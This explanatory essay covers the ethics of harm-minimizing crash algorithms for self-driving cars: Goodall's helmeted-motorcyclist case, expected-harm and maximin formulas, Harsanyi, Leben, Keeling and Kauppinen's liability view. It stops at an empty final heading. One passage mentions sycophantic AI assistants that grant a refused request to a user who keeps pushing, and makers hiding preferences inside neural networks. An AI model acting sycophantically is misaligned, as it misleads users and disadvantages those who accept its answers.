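# When Harm-Minimizing AI Puts the Burden on the Resilient and the Cooperative

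## How minimizing total harm can burden the protected and the cooperative

Harm minimization means choosing the option with the lowest total expected harm, whoever bears it. Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. The idea suits engineers because software can estimate and compare these totals. But the lowest total often comes from directing harm at the person it would hurt least, who may be the one who bought protection or followed the rules.

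In the best-known example, a self-driving car must hit one of two motorcyclists, and only one of them is wearing a helmet. The helmeted rider is more likely to survive, so a car that minimizes harm will hit that rider.

The example comes from Noah Goodall, a transportation researcher in Virginia, and Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University. In *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2014), Goodall responded to critics who thought that driving software needs no ethics because a car should simply minimize damage. He argued that a program which measures damage in money would steer toward a helmeted rider, who is less likely to suffer costly brain damage, and so would consistently favor riders without helmets over those with them. Goodall wrote in a companion paper, *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2014), that many people would find this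 outcome unfair, partly because "those who paid for safety are targeted" while riders who spent nothing on it escape.

Lin presented the case to general readers the same year in an article for *WIRED*. Lin used the term "crash optimization" for programming a vehicle to choose among collisions when it cannot avoid them all. According to Liu (2018), in *Three Types of Structural Discrimination Introduced by Autonomous Vehicles*, Lin objected that the burden falls on exactly the people who took prudent steps to reduce their own risk.

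### Goodall's formula and a worked case

Goodall gave the calculation what the companion paper calls a primitive form. For each path the car could take, the software lists the possible outcomes, multiplies the severity of each by its probability on that path, and adds up the products:

$$f(X) = \sum_{x \in X} s(x)\,P(x \mid X)$$

Here X is the set of outcomes a path could lead to, x is a single outcome, s(x) is its severity, and P(x | X) is its probability if the car takes that path. The car takes the path with the lowest f.

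Goodall introduced the formula with a different emergency. A bus drifts into the car's lane on a two-lane bridge. The car can drive off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash involving only the car. It can hit the bus head-on, which causes a moderate crash for both vehicles. Or it can try to squeeze past. This ends well if the bus corrects its course, but the bus will probably not do so, and then the crash is severe. The formula lets the software compare a certain harm with an uncertain one. Goodall thought the hard technical part was estimating the probabilities and the hard moral part was defining the severity function, because someone has to put death, injury and property damage on a single scale.

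In the motorcyclist example, suppose that being hit by the car kills a helmeted rider with probability 0.3 and a bareheaded rider with probability 0.5, and that only deaths count as harm, each with a severity of 1. Then f is 0.3 for the path toward the helmeted rider and 0.5 for the path toward the bareheaded one, so the car hits the helmeted rider. These risks are invented, but the gap between them is realistic. The helmet reduces the risk of death by 40 percent here, and an essay in Zócalo Public Square cites an estimate from the US road-safety agency that helmets reduce fatalities by 22 to 42 percent.

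It helps to compare the minimizing car with one that tosses a coin, and with one that always spares the helmeted rider.

| What the car does | Helmeted rider's risk of death | Bareheaded rider's risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Minimizes expected deaths | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Always hits the bareheaded rider | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Compared with the coin toss, minimizing saves a tenth of a life on average by doubling the helmeted rider's risk, from 0.15 to 0.30, and cutting the other rider's from 0.25 to zero. The formula includes only severities and probabilities, not whose they are or why one of them is low. Anyone who objects to minimizing therefore has to explain why the extra 0.15 for one rider should count against a net saving of 0.10. Someone might prefer the last row of the table because the bareheaded rider was reckless, but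 they would no longer be minimizing harm, since they would accept more expected deaths to put the risk on the rider they think deserves it.

Many people's first reaction is to refuse to choose. Robohub's *Autonomous car poll* (2014) presented Lin's case to readers of the robotics site, along with his worry that a rule of hitting the helmeted rider would discourage helmets. Only 2 percent wanted the car to hit the helmeted rider and 10 percent the bareheaded one, while 48 percent wanted to leave it to chance, mostly by having the car brake and do nothing else. An informal poll of robotics enthusiasts is weak evidence about the public, but it does show that few of these respondents wanted to minimize harm when they could see who would bear it.

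In the Zócalo essay, the car can also hit the truck that has stopped in front of it, which would slightly injure the car's own occupant, who is in a big car with high safety ratings. Harm minimization now spares both motorcyclists and puts the harm on the occupant, who is again the best-protected person in the scene. This result is much easier to accept because the injury is slight and falls on someone who chose to travel in the car that is about to crash. So the original case can't look unfair only because the harm goes to the best-protected person.

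### Resilient parties and cooperative parties

A burden is a harm, risk, delay or cost that an allocation places on someone. Economists have several well-developed accounts of how to share benefits fairly, but burdens are harder. A central idea in those accounts is the core. Roughly, an outcome is in the core if no subgroup could do better by breaking away with its share of the resources. *Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions* (2026) points out that the core becomes hard to define when a group must choose a single outcome that is bad for its members. Part of the problem is that any subgroup would gladly break away from a burden. A programmer who doubts that an AI should aim for the lowest total harm has had no agreed formal definition of fairness to use instead.

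A resilient party is someone who is harmed less than others by the same event. Some people are resilient because they chose protection, like a rider who wears a helmet or a driver who picked a car for its crash-test results. Goodall notes that a harm-minimizing car, forced to hit one of two vehicles in a severe crash, would hit the one with the higher safety rating.

Others are more likely to survive a crash because of their age or sex. Goodall quotes figures that Leonard Evans, a traffic-safety researcher, drew from US records of fatal crashes. When two drivers are in the same crash, a woman is 28 percent more likely to die than a man of similar age, and a 70-year-old is three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old. Harm-minimizing software that could read age and sex from a face would, other things being equal, steer toward young men. They may well object, but they did not pay for their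 safety, as the helmeted rider did, so they cannot object on that ground.

Wealth also reduces the harm people suffer, but whether software puts more or less of the burden on the wealthy depends on what it counts as harm. A household with savings and a generator loses less in a power cut than a household with neither. Goodall observes that a driving program that minimizes cost would hit the cheaper of two cars, while one that minimizes injury would hit the safer one. If safer cars tend to cost more, these programs burden opposite groups of drivers, though the engineers behind each could truthfully say it minimizes harm.

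A cooperative party is someone who follows the rules, does their share or accepts a refusal without pressing. The helmeted rider can be both resilient and cooperative, because a helmet protects the rider and wearing one obeys the law where helmets are required. A sober driver is also both. By Evans's figures, a drunk driver is twice as likely to die as a sober one in the same crash, because alcohol affects many of the body's organs. A harm-minimizing car that could detect drunkenness would therefore hit the sober driver rather than the drunk one.

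The resilient person, though, is often not the cooperative one. The robust 20-year-old may be speeding, and a frail patient may wait quietly while a stronger one complains. One could argue that the 20-year-old should bear more because strong people can, but that argument doesn't justify keeping the frail patient waiting. The patient can object that nobody should lose out by doing their part, but a speeding driver can't, however young.

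Cooperative people can also bear a burden that isn't needed to reduce total harm. *Credit Fairness* (2026) reports simulations of four sets of rules for sharing a pool of resources, all of which gave participants the same total benefit. Under two of them, every participant did at least as well as they would have with a constant allocation of their own. Under the other two, about 36 percent of participants did worse by sharing, although the largest loss was only about 4 percent. A designer who considered only the total would have no reason to choose the rules under which nobody lost.

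### One decision and a standing rule

A human driver who swerves into one motorcyclist instead of another makes the decision in about a second, and probably could not explain it afterwards. A self-driving car applies an allocation rule, a standing policy for deciding who bears a burden. Goodall stresses that a programmer settles the logic months or years before the crash. The same code may then run in a whole fleet. "Algorithms become policy," according to a World Economic Forum (2018) article on self-driving cars in everyday traffic.

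Nobody could infer a policy from one crash like the one in the table, but after a thousand the policy would be obvious, and people could judge it. If the cars tossed coins, 400 riders would die on average, 150 with helmets and 250 without. If the cars minimized harm, 300 would die, all of them wearing helmets.

Liu, a legal scholar at the University of Copenhagen, bases an argument about discrimination on this difference. Liu accepts that either choice may be defensible in an isolated crash, because people reasonably disagree about which is right. But once the choice is written into code that many cars run, people who share some feature carry extra risk wherever those cars go. Liu doubts that existing law would help them much, because the manufacturer can defend the car's choice in each crash as the least harmful one available and say that it never intended to discriminate against anyone.

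*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion from safety engineering. It describes a hypothetical driving system that lowers total deaths but kills more of the emergency responders working at roadside crash scenes, who are on the road only to do their job. Goodall had raised the same possibility with cyclists, whose deaths might rise while total deaths fell. The 2024 paper concludes that an acceptable system must not only lower total deaths but also respect constraints on its patterns of behavior.

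An allocation rule can have this effect without a crash, which matters because crashes with exactly two possible victims are rare. Krügel and Uhl (2022) argue in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* that self-driving cars also distribute risk among road users in regular traffic, whether or not anyone designed them to. For example, a car that keeps slightly further from a truck on its left gets closer to a cyclist on its right. The difference in risk on any one trip is tiny, but over millions of trips it causes injuries.

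Whether such a pattern is unfair depends partly on whether one judges it ex ante, by the risks people face beforehand, or ex post, by what happens to them. Ex ante, the helmeted rider does better with the coin toss, which lowers their risk from 0.30 to 0.15. Ex post, the coin toss has still put one person in front of a car, and if that person dies, the family may take little comfort from knowing that the toss could have gone the other way.

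"Beforehand" is also ambiguous. Suppose a rider wears a helmet on half of all trips and is equally likely to be either of the two motorcyclists. If the car minimizes harm, this rider's risk is the average of 0.30 and zero, or 0.15. If the car tosses a coin, it is the average of 0.15 and 0.25, or 0.20. Before knowing which trip will go wrong, this rider has reason to prefer minimizing. A rider who always wears a helmet has no such reason to agree to it, because their risk is 0.30 if the car minimizes harm and 0.15 if it tosses a coin.

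### The same structure off the road

Hospitals and transplant programs have to rank patients when care or organs are scarce. Under this triage, patients who can wait often have to, and they bear the delay and the risk of getting worse in the meantime. Goodall suggested the values that medicine uses to choose transplant recipients as a possible starting point for a crash metric.

Load-shedding means deliberately cutting power to some customers to keep the whole grid from failing. An operator who wants to minimize total loss will put the burden of the outage on the customers who lose least from it, such as a business with its own generator.

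When a system yields to pressure, the burden falls on the cooperative party, whose resilience may matter little. AI assistants can be sycophantic, meaning that they tend to agree with or give in to a user for reasons other than the merits. A sycophantic assistant may refuse a request and then grant it to a user who keeps pushing, while a user who accepted the first refusal goes without. A self-driving car that brakes for every driver who cuts in delays its own passengers and the people queuing behind them.

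Several of these systems involve no machine learning. A transplant score can be a fixed formula, and a load-shedding plan can be a rotating schedule or an ordinary optimization program. Goodall proposed explicit rules for the first generation of crash software, with neural networks to follow later. Chat assistants, by contrast, get their behavior from training. Liu argues that burdens can fall on the same people either way, because learning systems with similar goals and constraints tend to converge on similar behavior even if they never communicate. An inspector can search hand-written code for a line that favors one group, but Goodall warned that a manufacturer could hide a preference for its own passengers inside a neural network, where outsiders would discover it only by analyzing long-term crash trends.

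## The case for letting the stronger party bear the harm

The defense of the harm-minimizing car is that both riders matter equally. If a death is equally bad whoever dies, a 0.3 chance of killing the helmeted rider is better than a 0.5 chance of killing the bareheaded one, so the car should steer toward the helmeted rider. A programmer who sent the car the other way would have to value the helmeted rider's life at more than one and two-thirds times the bareheaded rider's. Someone can accept this defense without thinking that the helmeted rider deserves to be hit. On this view, wearing a helmet merits neither credit nor blame, and the helmet is simply evidence of how bad a collision would be, as the car's speed is.

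Utilitarians hold the general form of this view. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, define classical utilitarianism as the doctrine that well-being consists in pleasure or happiness, that the good is the sum of well-being, and that acting rightly means maximizing the good. They point out that the summing long lacked a clear foundation. Mill, Sidgwick and Hare all argued for utilitarianism but took the summing for granted. The gap matters here because the helmeted rider objects to summing and can fairly ask why anyone should add the two riders' risks together. Minimizing harm beats a coin toss by a tenth of a life only if those risks are added.

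Gustafsson and Kowalczyk credit the economist John Harsanyi with the first compelling answer. As a rule utilitarian, he judged moral rules by how much good they do across society, an approach that suits a policy that runs in a whole fleet of cars. Harsanyi (1985) held that equal consideration of everyone's interests was the only kind of equality valuable in itself. He thought justice and fairness were important but sometimes had to yield to other values that raise utility.

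### Choosing a rule without knowing which rider one is

Harsanyi's answer starts from a selfish person. Suppose this person must choose a rule for a society of N people without knowing which of them they will be, and treats each position as equally likely. Hübner and White (2018), in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, set out the arithmetic. If U<sub>i</sub> is the utility of position i, the person's expected utility is

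$$EU = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{N}\,U_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} U_i$$

The right-hand side is the society's average utility, so even a selfish person who doesn't know their place in the society will choose the rule that a utilitarian would choose. Mongin (2001) places the argument in a long philosophical tradition that treats impartiality as the mark of a moral judgment, and names the economist William Vickrey as an earlier source.

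With two motorcyclists (N = 2), the formula shows why someone equally likely to be either rider should prefer minimizing harm, which carries a risk of 0.15, to a coin toss, which carries a risk of 0.20.

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller applied this reasoning to self-driving cars, as Hübner and White recount. They imagine that owners choose their own cars' crash settings. Whatever others choose, each owner is safer in a car that protects its occupants above all else, so everyone ends up with such a car, including people who would have accepted a harm-minimizing one if others had too. This puts each of them in more danger than if every car minimized harm. It is a prisoner's dilemma, in which choices that are rational for each person leave everyone worse off, and Gogoll and Müller conclude that even selfish owners should want a mandatory setting. Since owners can't know which position they will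 occupy in a future accident, they should treat all positions as equally likely and ask for the setting that minimizes harm.

Hübner and White observe that Harsanyi imposes ignorance as a moral constraint, to make the choice just, whereas Gogoll and Müller take it to be a fact about accidents. If it is a fact, the argument weakens once people know which rider they are likely to be. For crashes in which exactly one of the two riders has a helmet, let h be the probability that a particular person is the helmeted rider. Their risk is 0.30h if the car minimizes harm and 0.15h + 0.25(1 − h) if it tosses a coin. These risks are equal when h is 0.625. Anyone who expects to be the helmeted rider in more than five-eighths of such crashes is safer with the coin, and people who always wear a helmet know they are in this group.

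Gogoll and Müller could reply that a careful motorcyclist is also a pedestrian on other days, when a rule that steers cars away from fragile people protects them. Over a lifetime, the rider may gain more from the rule as a pedestrian than they lose from it as a helmeted rider. Whether they do depends on how they travel and how often each kind of crash happens. The reply is weaker for someone who is young and robust, owns a very safe car and rarely walks.

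Harsanyi's version still holds despite this knowledge, because the chooser has to set it aside. A judge who discovers that one litigant is a cousin must still rule as if they didn't know, and the helmeted rider must likewise assess the rule as if they might have been the other rider. But the argument then no longer shows that the rule is in the rider's interest, only that the rider would accept it if they were impartial in Harsanyi's sense.

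One can be impartial in a different sense and still want the coin toss. In *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem*, Grant and colleagues (2010) distinguish an identity lottery, which is an imagined chance of being one person or another, from an outcome lottery, which is a real chance that someone faces. The coin toss is an outcome lottery because it gives the helmeted rider an even chance of escaping the car. Under minimizing, the 0.15 comes mainly from an identity lottery, an imagined half chance of being the rider who bears the whole 0.30. Grant and colleagues prove that an observer who must be indifferent between the two kinds of lottery has to accept Harsanyi's utilitarianism and ignore fairness. If the observer need not be indifferent, similar axioms lead to a broader family of views, some of which leave room for fairness. So the case for minimizing depends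 on the premise that an imagined chance of having been someone else is as good as a real chance of escape, which the helmeted rider has a reason to reject.

Hübner and White raise a different objection, comparing the argument with the philosopher John Harris's "survival lottery", in which a computer picks a healthy person at random to be killed whenever that person's organs could save two or more dying patients. Each member of such a society is more likely to receive an organ than to die for one, so a selfish person who didn't know their position would sign up. Most people find the scheme monstrous. Hübner and White infer that a crash rule must distinguish people already involved in the danger from people outside it, which a calculation of chances alone does not do.

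This objection counts against harm minimization in general, but it has little force in the original motorcycle case, where the car must hit one of two riders on the road and neither is a bystander. Suppose instead that the car is heading for the bareheaded rider and the helmeted one has stopped on the shoulder. Minimizing harm still means steering into the helmeted rider, who is now in much the same position as the healthy person whose number was drawn.

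### The comparison with taxes

Many people who dislike the harm-minimizing car accept that those who can more easily bear a tax should pay more of it. If that is fair, it may also be fair for the car to put more risk on those who can more easily bear it.

Economists have disagreed about what "more easily" should mean. John Stuart Mill, in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), held that taxes should impose an equal sacrifice on everyone, meaning an equal loss of well-being rather than an equal sum of money. He also thought this would minimize the total sacrifice. Francis Edgeworth showed in the 1890s that the two aims conflict. If each extra unit of money matters less to people the more they have, the total sacrifice is smallest when money is taken from the richest first. Arthur Pigou later made least total sacrifice the ultimate principle of taxation.

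Suppose that one person holds 100, another holds 50, and together they must give up 20. Let utility be the natural logarithm of what a person holds. A person's sacrifice is then

$$\ln(\text{holding before}) - \ln(\text{holding after})$$

| Rule | Richer person pays | Poorer person pays | Richer person's sacrifice | Poorer person's sacrifice | Total sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum total sacrifice | 20 | 0 | 0.223 | 0 | 0.223 |
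| Equal sacrifice | 13.3 | 6.7 | 0.143 | 0.143 | 0.286 |
| Equal payments | 10 | 10 | 0.105 | 0.223 | 0.329 |

With logarithmic utility, losing one more unit lowers a person's utility by an amount inversely proportional to what they hold. Even when the richer person is down to 80, losing the next unit hurts them less than losing the first unit would hurt someone with 50, so minimizing total sacrifice means taking all 20 from the richer person. Equal sacrifice means taking the same proportion from both, here 13.3 percent.

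The minimizing car follows Edgeworth and Pigou, not Mill. It puts the whole collision on the person who loses less from it, just as the richer person makes the whole payment in the first row of the table. So a helmeted rider can consistently object to the car while supporting progressive taxes on the ground of equal sacrifice, which under many assumptions about utility still requires the rich to pay a larger share of their income. Even supporters of minimum sacrifice have been reluctant to apply it fully. Edgeworth stopped short of leveling incomes because of the damage to production, and Harsanyi recommended moderate redistribution that preserves incentives.

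Other differences between money and lives weaken the comparison further. Two people can split a payment of 20 in any proportion, but they can't split a death, so the software can divide only the risk of death between them. A government can refund a taxpayer it has overcharged, but nobody can reverse a death. And after paying the full 20, the richer person still has 80 to the other's 50, so the tax has narrowed the gap between them without reversing it. If the helmeted rider dies and the other is unhurt, the collision creates an inequality far larger than any difference the helmet made.

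Under minimum sacrifice, the richer person also stops bearing the whole tax once they are down to 50, and the two split any further payment equally. The crash rule never reaches a point where the burden is shared, because its formula uses only the risks in the current crash. After a thousand crashes between the same two groups have killed 300 helmeted riders, the car still steers toward the helmeted rider in the next one.

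The comparison with taxes therefore supports minimizing harm best when the harm is small or someone can compensate for it, as with a repair bill or a delay, and much less when the rule decides who dies. The comparison helps explain why the bruised occupant in the Zócalo variation seems to have little to complain about.

### Priority for the worst-off

One can defend sparing the bareheaded rider without adding up risks by appealing to maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst-off person fares best. Somebody faces a 0.5 risk of death if the car hits that rider, but nobody faces more than 0.3 if it hits the helmeted one. The idea entered political philosophy through John Rawls, who argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that people should choose the principles of their society behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides who they are. Rawls thought they would try to make the worst position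 as good as possible, since any of them might end up in it.

Derek Leben, a philosopher at the University of Pittsburgh at Johnstown, turned this into a procedure for cars. Leben (2017), in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles*, offered it as an alternative to the utilitarian solution. It works like this:

1. The car lists the people whom it could affect and the actions open to it, and estimates each person's probability of survival under each action.
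2. For each action, it finds the lowest of these probabilities.
3. It takes the action for which that lowest probability is highest.
4. If two actions tie, it sets the tied values aside and compares the next-lowest ones, repeating this as often as necessary. If no values remain, it chooses at random.

Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) gives an example. A car can swerve into a wall, leaving its one passenger with a 0.01 chance of survival, or stay on course and hit four pedestrians, leaving each with a 0.05 chance. Anyone not put at risk by the choice has a 0.99 chance. The algorithm compares the lowest chance of survival under each option, which is 0.01 for swerving and 0.05 for staying on course, so the car hits the pedestrians. On average, about 3.8 people die, compared with about 1.0 if it swerves. If the passenger had the 0.05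 chance and the pedestrians the 0.01, the car would swerve. A utilitarian would swerve in both cases.

In the motorcyclist case, the maximin procedure also steers the car into the helmeted rider, because the lowest survival probability is 0.7 if the car steers toward that rider and 0.5 if it steers away. A designer therefore cannot protect people who buy helmets by switching from harm minimization to maximin, since both rules put the burden on the resilient party when there is one person on each side.

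They lead to different choices when the numbers of people differ. Suppose the car must hit either one frail person, who would die with probability 0.6, or three robust people, who would each die with probability 0.3.

| Whom the car hits | Expected deaths | Highest risk to any one person |
|---|---|---|
| One frail person | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Three robust people | 0.9 | 0.3 |

A minimizing car hits the frail person, and a maximin car hits the three robust people. Minimizing gives resilient people some protection when there are enough of them, because their smaller risks add up, but maximin gives them none. It would send the car into a hundred people who each had a 0.3 risk of death, killing thirty on average, to spare one person with a 0.6 risk. Robust people are therefore at greater risk under maximin, which favors the worst-off, than under minimizing, which ignores who bears the harm.

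Leben (2019), in *Ethics for Robots*, revised the fourth step of the procedure. The original version removed all the tied values at once. If a car had to choose between one certain death and five, the worst outcomes would be equal, so it would remove every death from the comparison and choose at random. Leben realized that this method could rank two options equally even when one was better for somebody and worse for nobody. The new version, called leximin, removes one tied value at a time, so the car saves the five.

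The number of people now matters, but only when the worst risks are exactly equal. If the three robust people would each die with probability 0.59, the car still hits them, which results in 1.77 expected deaths instead of 0.6. At 0.60 each, it hits the frail person. No sensor can distinguish a risk of 0.59 from one of 0.60 in the moment before a crash, and it is hard to believe that more than one expected death should depend on the difference. Leben predicts that over millions of interactions a utilitarian algorithm would produce fewer collisions in total, while the Rawlsian one might produce fewer fatal collisions, but at least in cases like this one, the Rawlsian algorithm produces more deaths.

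Leben responds to the complaint about helmets that the algorithm doesn't "target" or "punish" anybody, because its purpose is to raise the lowest chance of survival. Leben also argues that if leximin is the best rule from behind the veil of ignorance, its result is fair by definition. The first point seems right but irrelevant, because the helmeted rider can agree that nobody meant to punish them and still object to carrying the whole risk under a policy that someone chose in advance. The second shifts the dispute to whether the veil should hide the fact that one rider took care and the other didn't.

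Leben distinguishes health from wealth in a way that bears on the comparison with taxes. Suppose one person has a health score of 90 and five others have a score of 5. One action would bring everyone to 30, and another would raise the first person to 99 and the rest to 10. The first adds 65 points in total and the second only 34, but Leben prefers the second, because the first takes 60 points from one person to improve the condition of others. Health is a primary good, something people need whatever else they want, whereas wealth beyond essential resources is not. A state may therefore take money from the rich but not health from the healthy. This distinction doesn't protect the helmeted rider. If both riders start with a 0.99 chance of survival, a collision lowers the helmeted rider's chance by 0.29 and the bareheaded rider's by 0.49, so hitting the helmeted rider is still preferred because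 the loss is smaller.

A different measure of harm could reverse who counts as the stronger party. Leben considers weighting survival by quality-adjusted life years, a measure from medicine that counts remaining years of life and discounts those spent in poor health, but worries about public outrage. Suppose a collision would kill a 20-year-old with probability 0.1 and a 70-year-old with probability 0.3, the ratio in Evans's crash figures, and that they have 60 and 15 good years left. The expected loss is 6 years for the younger person and 4.5 for the older one. The car would therefore hit the 20-year-old if it minimized expected deaths, but the 70-year-old if it minimized the expected loss of good years.

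### Objections to maximin in a crash

The philosopher Geoff Keeling wrote the main critique of Leben's proposal, *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017). According to Nyholm's *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars* (2018), Keeling argues that Leben misinterprets how Rawls would reason about crashes and is wrong about what it would be rational to choose.

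Keeling doubts that a probability of survival is a primary good, even though survival is one. Rawls's parties choose how to distribute goods such as liberties and opportunities, while Leben's choose between gambles on their own survival, so Rawls's conclusions may not apply to Leben's case.

The second point draws on expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. One of its axioms, the Archimedean property, implies that if one prospect is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then a gamble that almost certainly gives the first, with a tiny chance of the third, is better than the second. Maximin violates this because it gives full weight to the worst prospect however unlikely it is. The result can be strange. Suppose a car can hit either a thousand people who would each die with probability 0.3, or one person who would die with probability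 0.31. Maximin selects the first option, even though someone equally likely to be any of the 1,001 people would face a risk of about 0.3 under that option and 0.0003 under the other.

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, made a similar complaint against Rawls, arguing that the principle leads to absurd decisions. Leben replies in his 2019 book with a case in which six people can either receive 10 units each or let one of them, whom nobody can identify beforehand, receive 120 while the rest get nothing. Each person's expected value is 20 under the unequal option and 10 under the equal one. Leben agrees that a self-interested person who knew all this would take the gamble. But he argues that the veil of ignorance should be "thick", hiding even how many people are in each position. Nobody could then calculate the odds, and Leben thinks it would be rational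 to make the worst position as good as possible.

But the car has the probabilities, or at least estimates of them. Hiding them from the imaginary chooser is a decision about what should count morally, and someone who thinks that a thousand people at a risk of 0.3 matter more than one at 0.31 will see no reason to hide them. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed in this way. On Moehler's reading, Rawls left probabilities out to model autonomy and reciprocity, while Harsanyi assumed equal probabilities to model impersonality, and neither simply made a mistake in decision theory.

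Leben also defends leximin with an argument from outside the theory. In games where people can gain by cooperating, leximin always leads to cooperation, and utilitarian rules sometimes fail to. That may be a good reason to use leximin for designing institutions, but it is a weaker reason to use it in a crash, where nobody gains from cooperating and the choice is only about who loses.

Leben, like Gogoll and Müller, sets moral values aside and asks what people would choose out of self-interest. Nyholm rejects this starting point. He expects that after a crash, people will want to know which moral value directly justified what the car did. A bereaved family may not be satisfied to hear that the person who died would have agreed to the rule if they hadn't known who they were. *Autonomous Driving and Public Reason* uses another of Rawls's ideas, that answers to fundamental political questions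 must be acceptable to reasonable citizens who hold incompatible moral doctrines. This counts against a state requiring the minimizing rule only because utilitarianism is true, but the state could still require it because fewer people would die.

### Limits on adding up small harms

Maximin ignores numbers too readily, but adding up harms without limit also has bad results. Kauppinen's *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* describes a driver who must choose between a risk of permanently damaging a cyclist's arm and an equal risk of setting off a rock slide that would destroy a thousand parked cars without hurting anybody. With enough cars, the total property loss would outweigh the arm on almost any scale that can compare the two. Kauppinen thinks the driver should still risk the rock slide.

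Kauppinen proposes a principle, "Minimize Relevant Harms", that builds on work by the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve. Under this principle, one should minimize the sum of morally relevant expected harms, other things being equal. A harm is relevant only if the person facing it has a strong enough claim to be spared, compared with the competing claims. No car owner's claim comes close to the cyclist's, so the owners' losses are left out of the sum. If the choice were between one person's arm and three other people's arms, all four claims would be relevant and the driver should spare the three. Kauppinen applies the principle only where nobody is responsible for creating the danger.

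Because the principle adds up comparable harms, it agrees with harm minimization in both cases above, provided that a 0.3 risk of death is strong enough to count against a risk of 0.5 or 0.6. The car hits the helmeted rider, and it hits the frail person instead of the three robust people. The principle disagrees with harm minimization when a great many resilient people would each suffer slightly. Suppose that a car can either hit the frail person or hit a bus and bruise a thousand passengers, and that the software rates a bruise at a thousandth of a death. The expected harm is 0.6 deaths for the frail person and the equivalent of 1.0 for the passengers, so a harm-minimizing car hits the frail person. Under the principle, the car should hit the bus if bruises are not relevant to a claim against being killed. The passengers then bear the burden because they are the stronger party, but this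 is much easier to defend than burdening the helmeted rider for the same reason, since no passenger stands to lose very much.

Kauppinen deliberately leaves the threshold of relevance rough, which is a problem for anyone who has to program it. Risk adds another difficulty. If each bruise is replaced with a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, each passenger has only a weak claim ex ante. If all of those claims drop out, the car hits the bus and one passenger dies on average, compared with 0.6 deaths if it hits the frail person. Ex post, any passenger who dies has lost as much as the frail person would have, and a claim against death is surely relevant. A programmer has to decide whether to count ex ante or ex post claims before applying the principle, and the decision matters most for safe vehicles full of people, where each person's risk is small.

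## The case for sparing those who took care or complied

Harm minimization and maximin both ignore whose conduct made a collision unavoidable. Kauppinen argues that this omission often leads to the wrong choice.

In Kauppinen's main example, three students, Tom, Dick and Harry, race each other home from a party, jump over a wall and land in front of a truck. The driver, Ricky, has no time to brake. She can hit the three of them or steer onto the footpath, where Sven is walking back to work. Suppose the truck kills anyone it hits with probability 0.5. The expected number of deaths is then 0.5 if she steers toward Sven and 1.5 if she stays on course, so a driver who minimized expected deaths would hit Sven. Kauppinen thinks that would be wrong, because the students' recklessness forced the choice on Ricky and Sven should not bear the consequences of their fun.

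On this account the students are liable to the harm, meaning that they have lost the right not to be harmed in this way through conduct they are responsible for. They don't deserve the harm, but hitting them would not wrong them, whereas hitting Sven would wrong him.

Causing the emergency is not enough to make someone liable. In a companion case, misleading signs send three marathon runners off the closed course. Still reasonably believing that the road is free of cars, they jump a traffic barrier and land in front of a car. The driver can hit either them or a pedestrian named Ned. Kauppinen would steer toward Ned, because all four people have equally strong rights and it is better to infringe one person's rights than three people's.

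Kauppinen sets three conditions for being responsible for a risky situation. The person must have been able to know that their action carried a non-negligible risk of creating it, must have had a reasonable alternative, and must have acted voluntarily. The marathon runners could not have known of the risk, and students running from a terrorist attack would have had no reasonable alternative, so neither group would be responsible. Anyone who meets all three conditions is liable if an accident becomes inevitable and the risk can be shifted to them. A driver or programmer should move the risk from people who are not liable to people who are, ideally in proportion to their liability. Kauppinen allows exceptions for catastrophes and for special duties, such as a parent's to a child, but he does not say how many reckless runners would have to be at risk before Ricky should swerve.

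### Roots in self-defense and luck egalitarianism

The idea of liability comes from the ethics of self-defense, which concerns whom a threatened person may harm. According to Kauppinen, Judith Thomson held that people can be liable to defensive harm even if they are not responsible for the threat they pose. An example is someone who is about to land on you because a villain pushed them off a cliff. Jeff McMahan found this implausible and tied liability to moral responsibility, which requires voluntarily doing something that foreseeably puts others at risk. On McMahan's view, a man is not liable if he flips a light switch without knowing that a terrorist has wired it to a bomb.

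McMahan's most controversial example is a conscientious driver, who maintains the car well and drives carefully until freak circumstances send it toward a pedestrian. McMahan holds that the pedestrian may kill the driver if she can't survive otherwise, because the driver chose an activity that imposes risks and is responsible when one of them materializes. He later treated liability as a matter of degree. The careful driver is only slightly liable, so the pedestrian should accept some of the harm if that makes the driver's loss much smaller. If she could save herself either by killing the driver or in a way that made the driver lose a leg and her lose a finger, she should choose the second.

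Jonathan Quong explained why responsibility should matter even when nobody is to blame. If an activity foreseeably risks harm and the harm occurs, it is fairer for the person who chose the activity to bear it than for someone who happened to be nearby. Kerah Gordon-Solmon linked this idea to luck egalitarianism, the view that people's shares should reflect their choices and not their luck. In *Responsibility, Desert, and Justice*, Knight defines it more exactly as the view that departures from equality are just if they reflect differences in how people have exercised responsibility. Luck egalitarians usually distinguish option luck, the outcome of a gamble someone chose to take, from brute luck, which is all other luck. Being hit by the truck would be bad option luck for the students but bad brute luck for Sven. A skeptic could say that Sven also gambled by walking beside a road. Kauppinen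 replies that a meteor might hit you at home, and that some risks are too small to count as gambles.

Extending the reasoning from self-defense to accidents needs an argument, because the students are not attacking anyone. The truck threatens Sven, and the students are its other possible victims. Kauppinen answers that the fairness idea was never specifically about attackers. He also draws on T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, on which a principle is tested by whether anyone could reasonably reject it. People have weaker grounds for rejecting a burden they had a real chance to avoid, and the students, unlike Sven, had one. This second argument is stronger because it works whether or not the students resemble attackers.

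### What follows for self-driving cars

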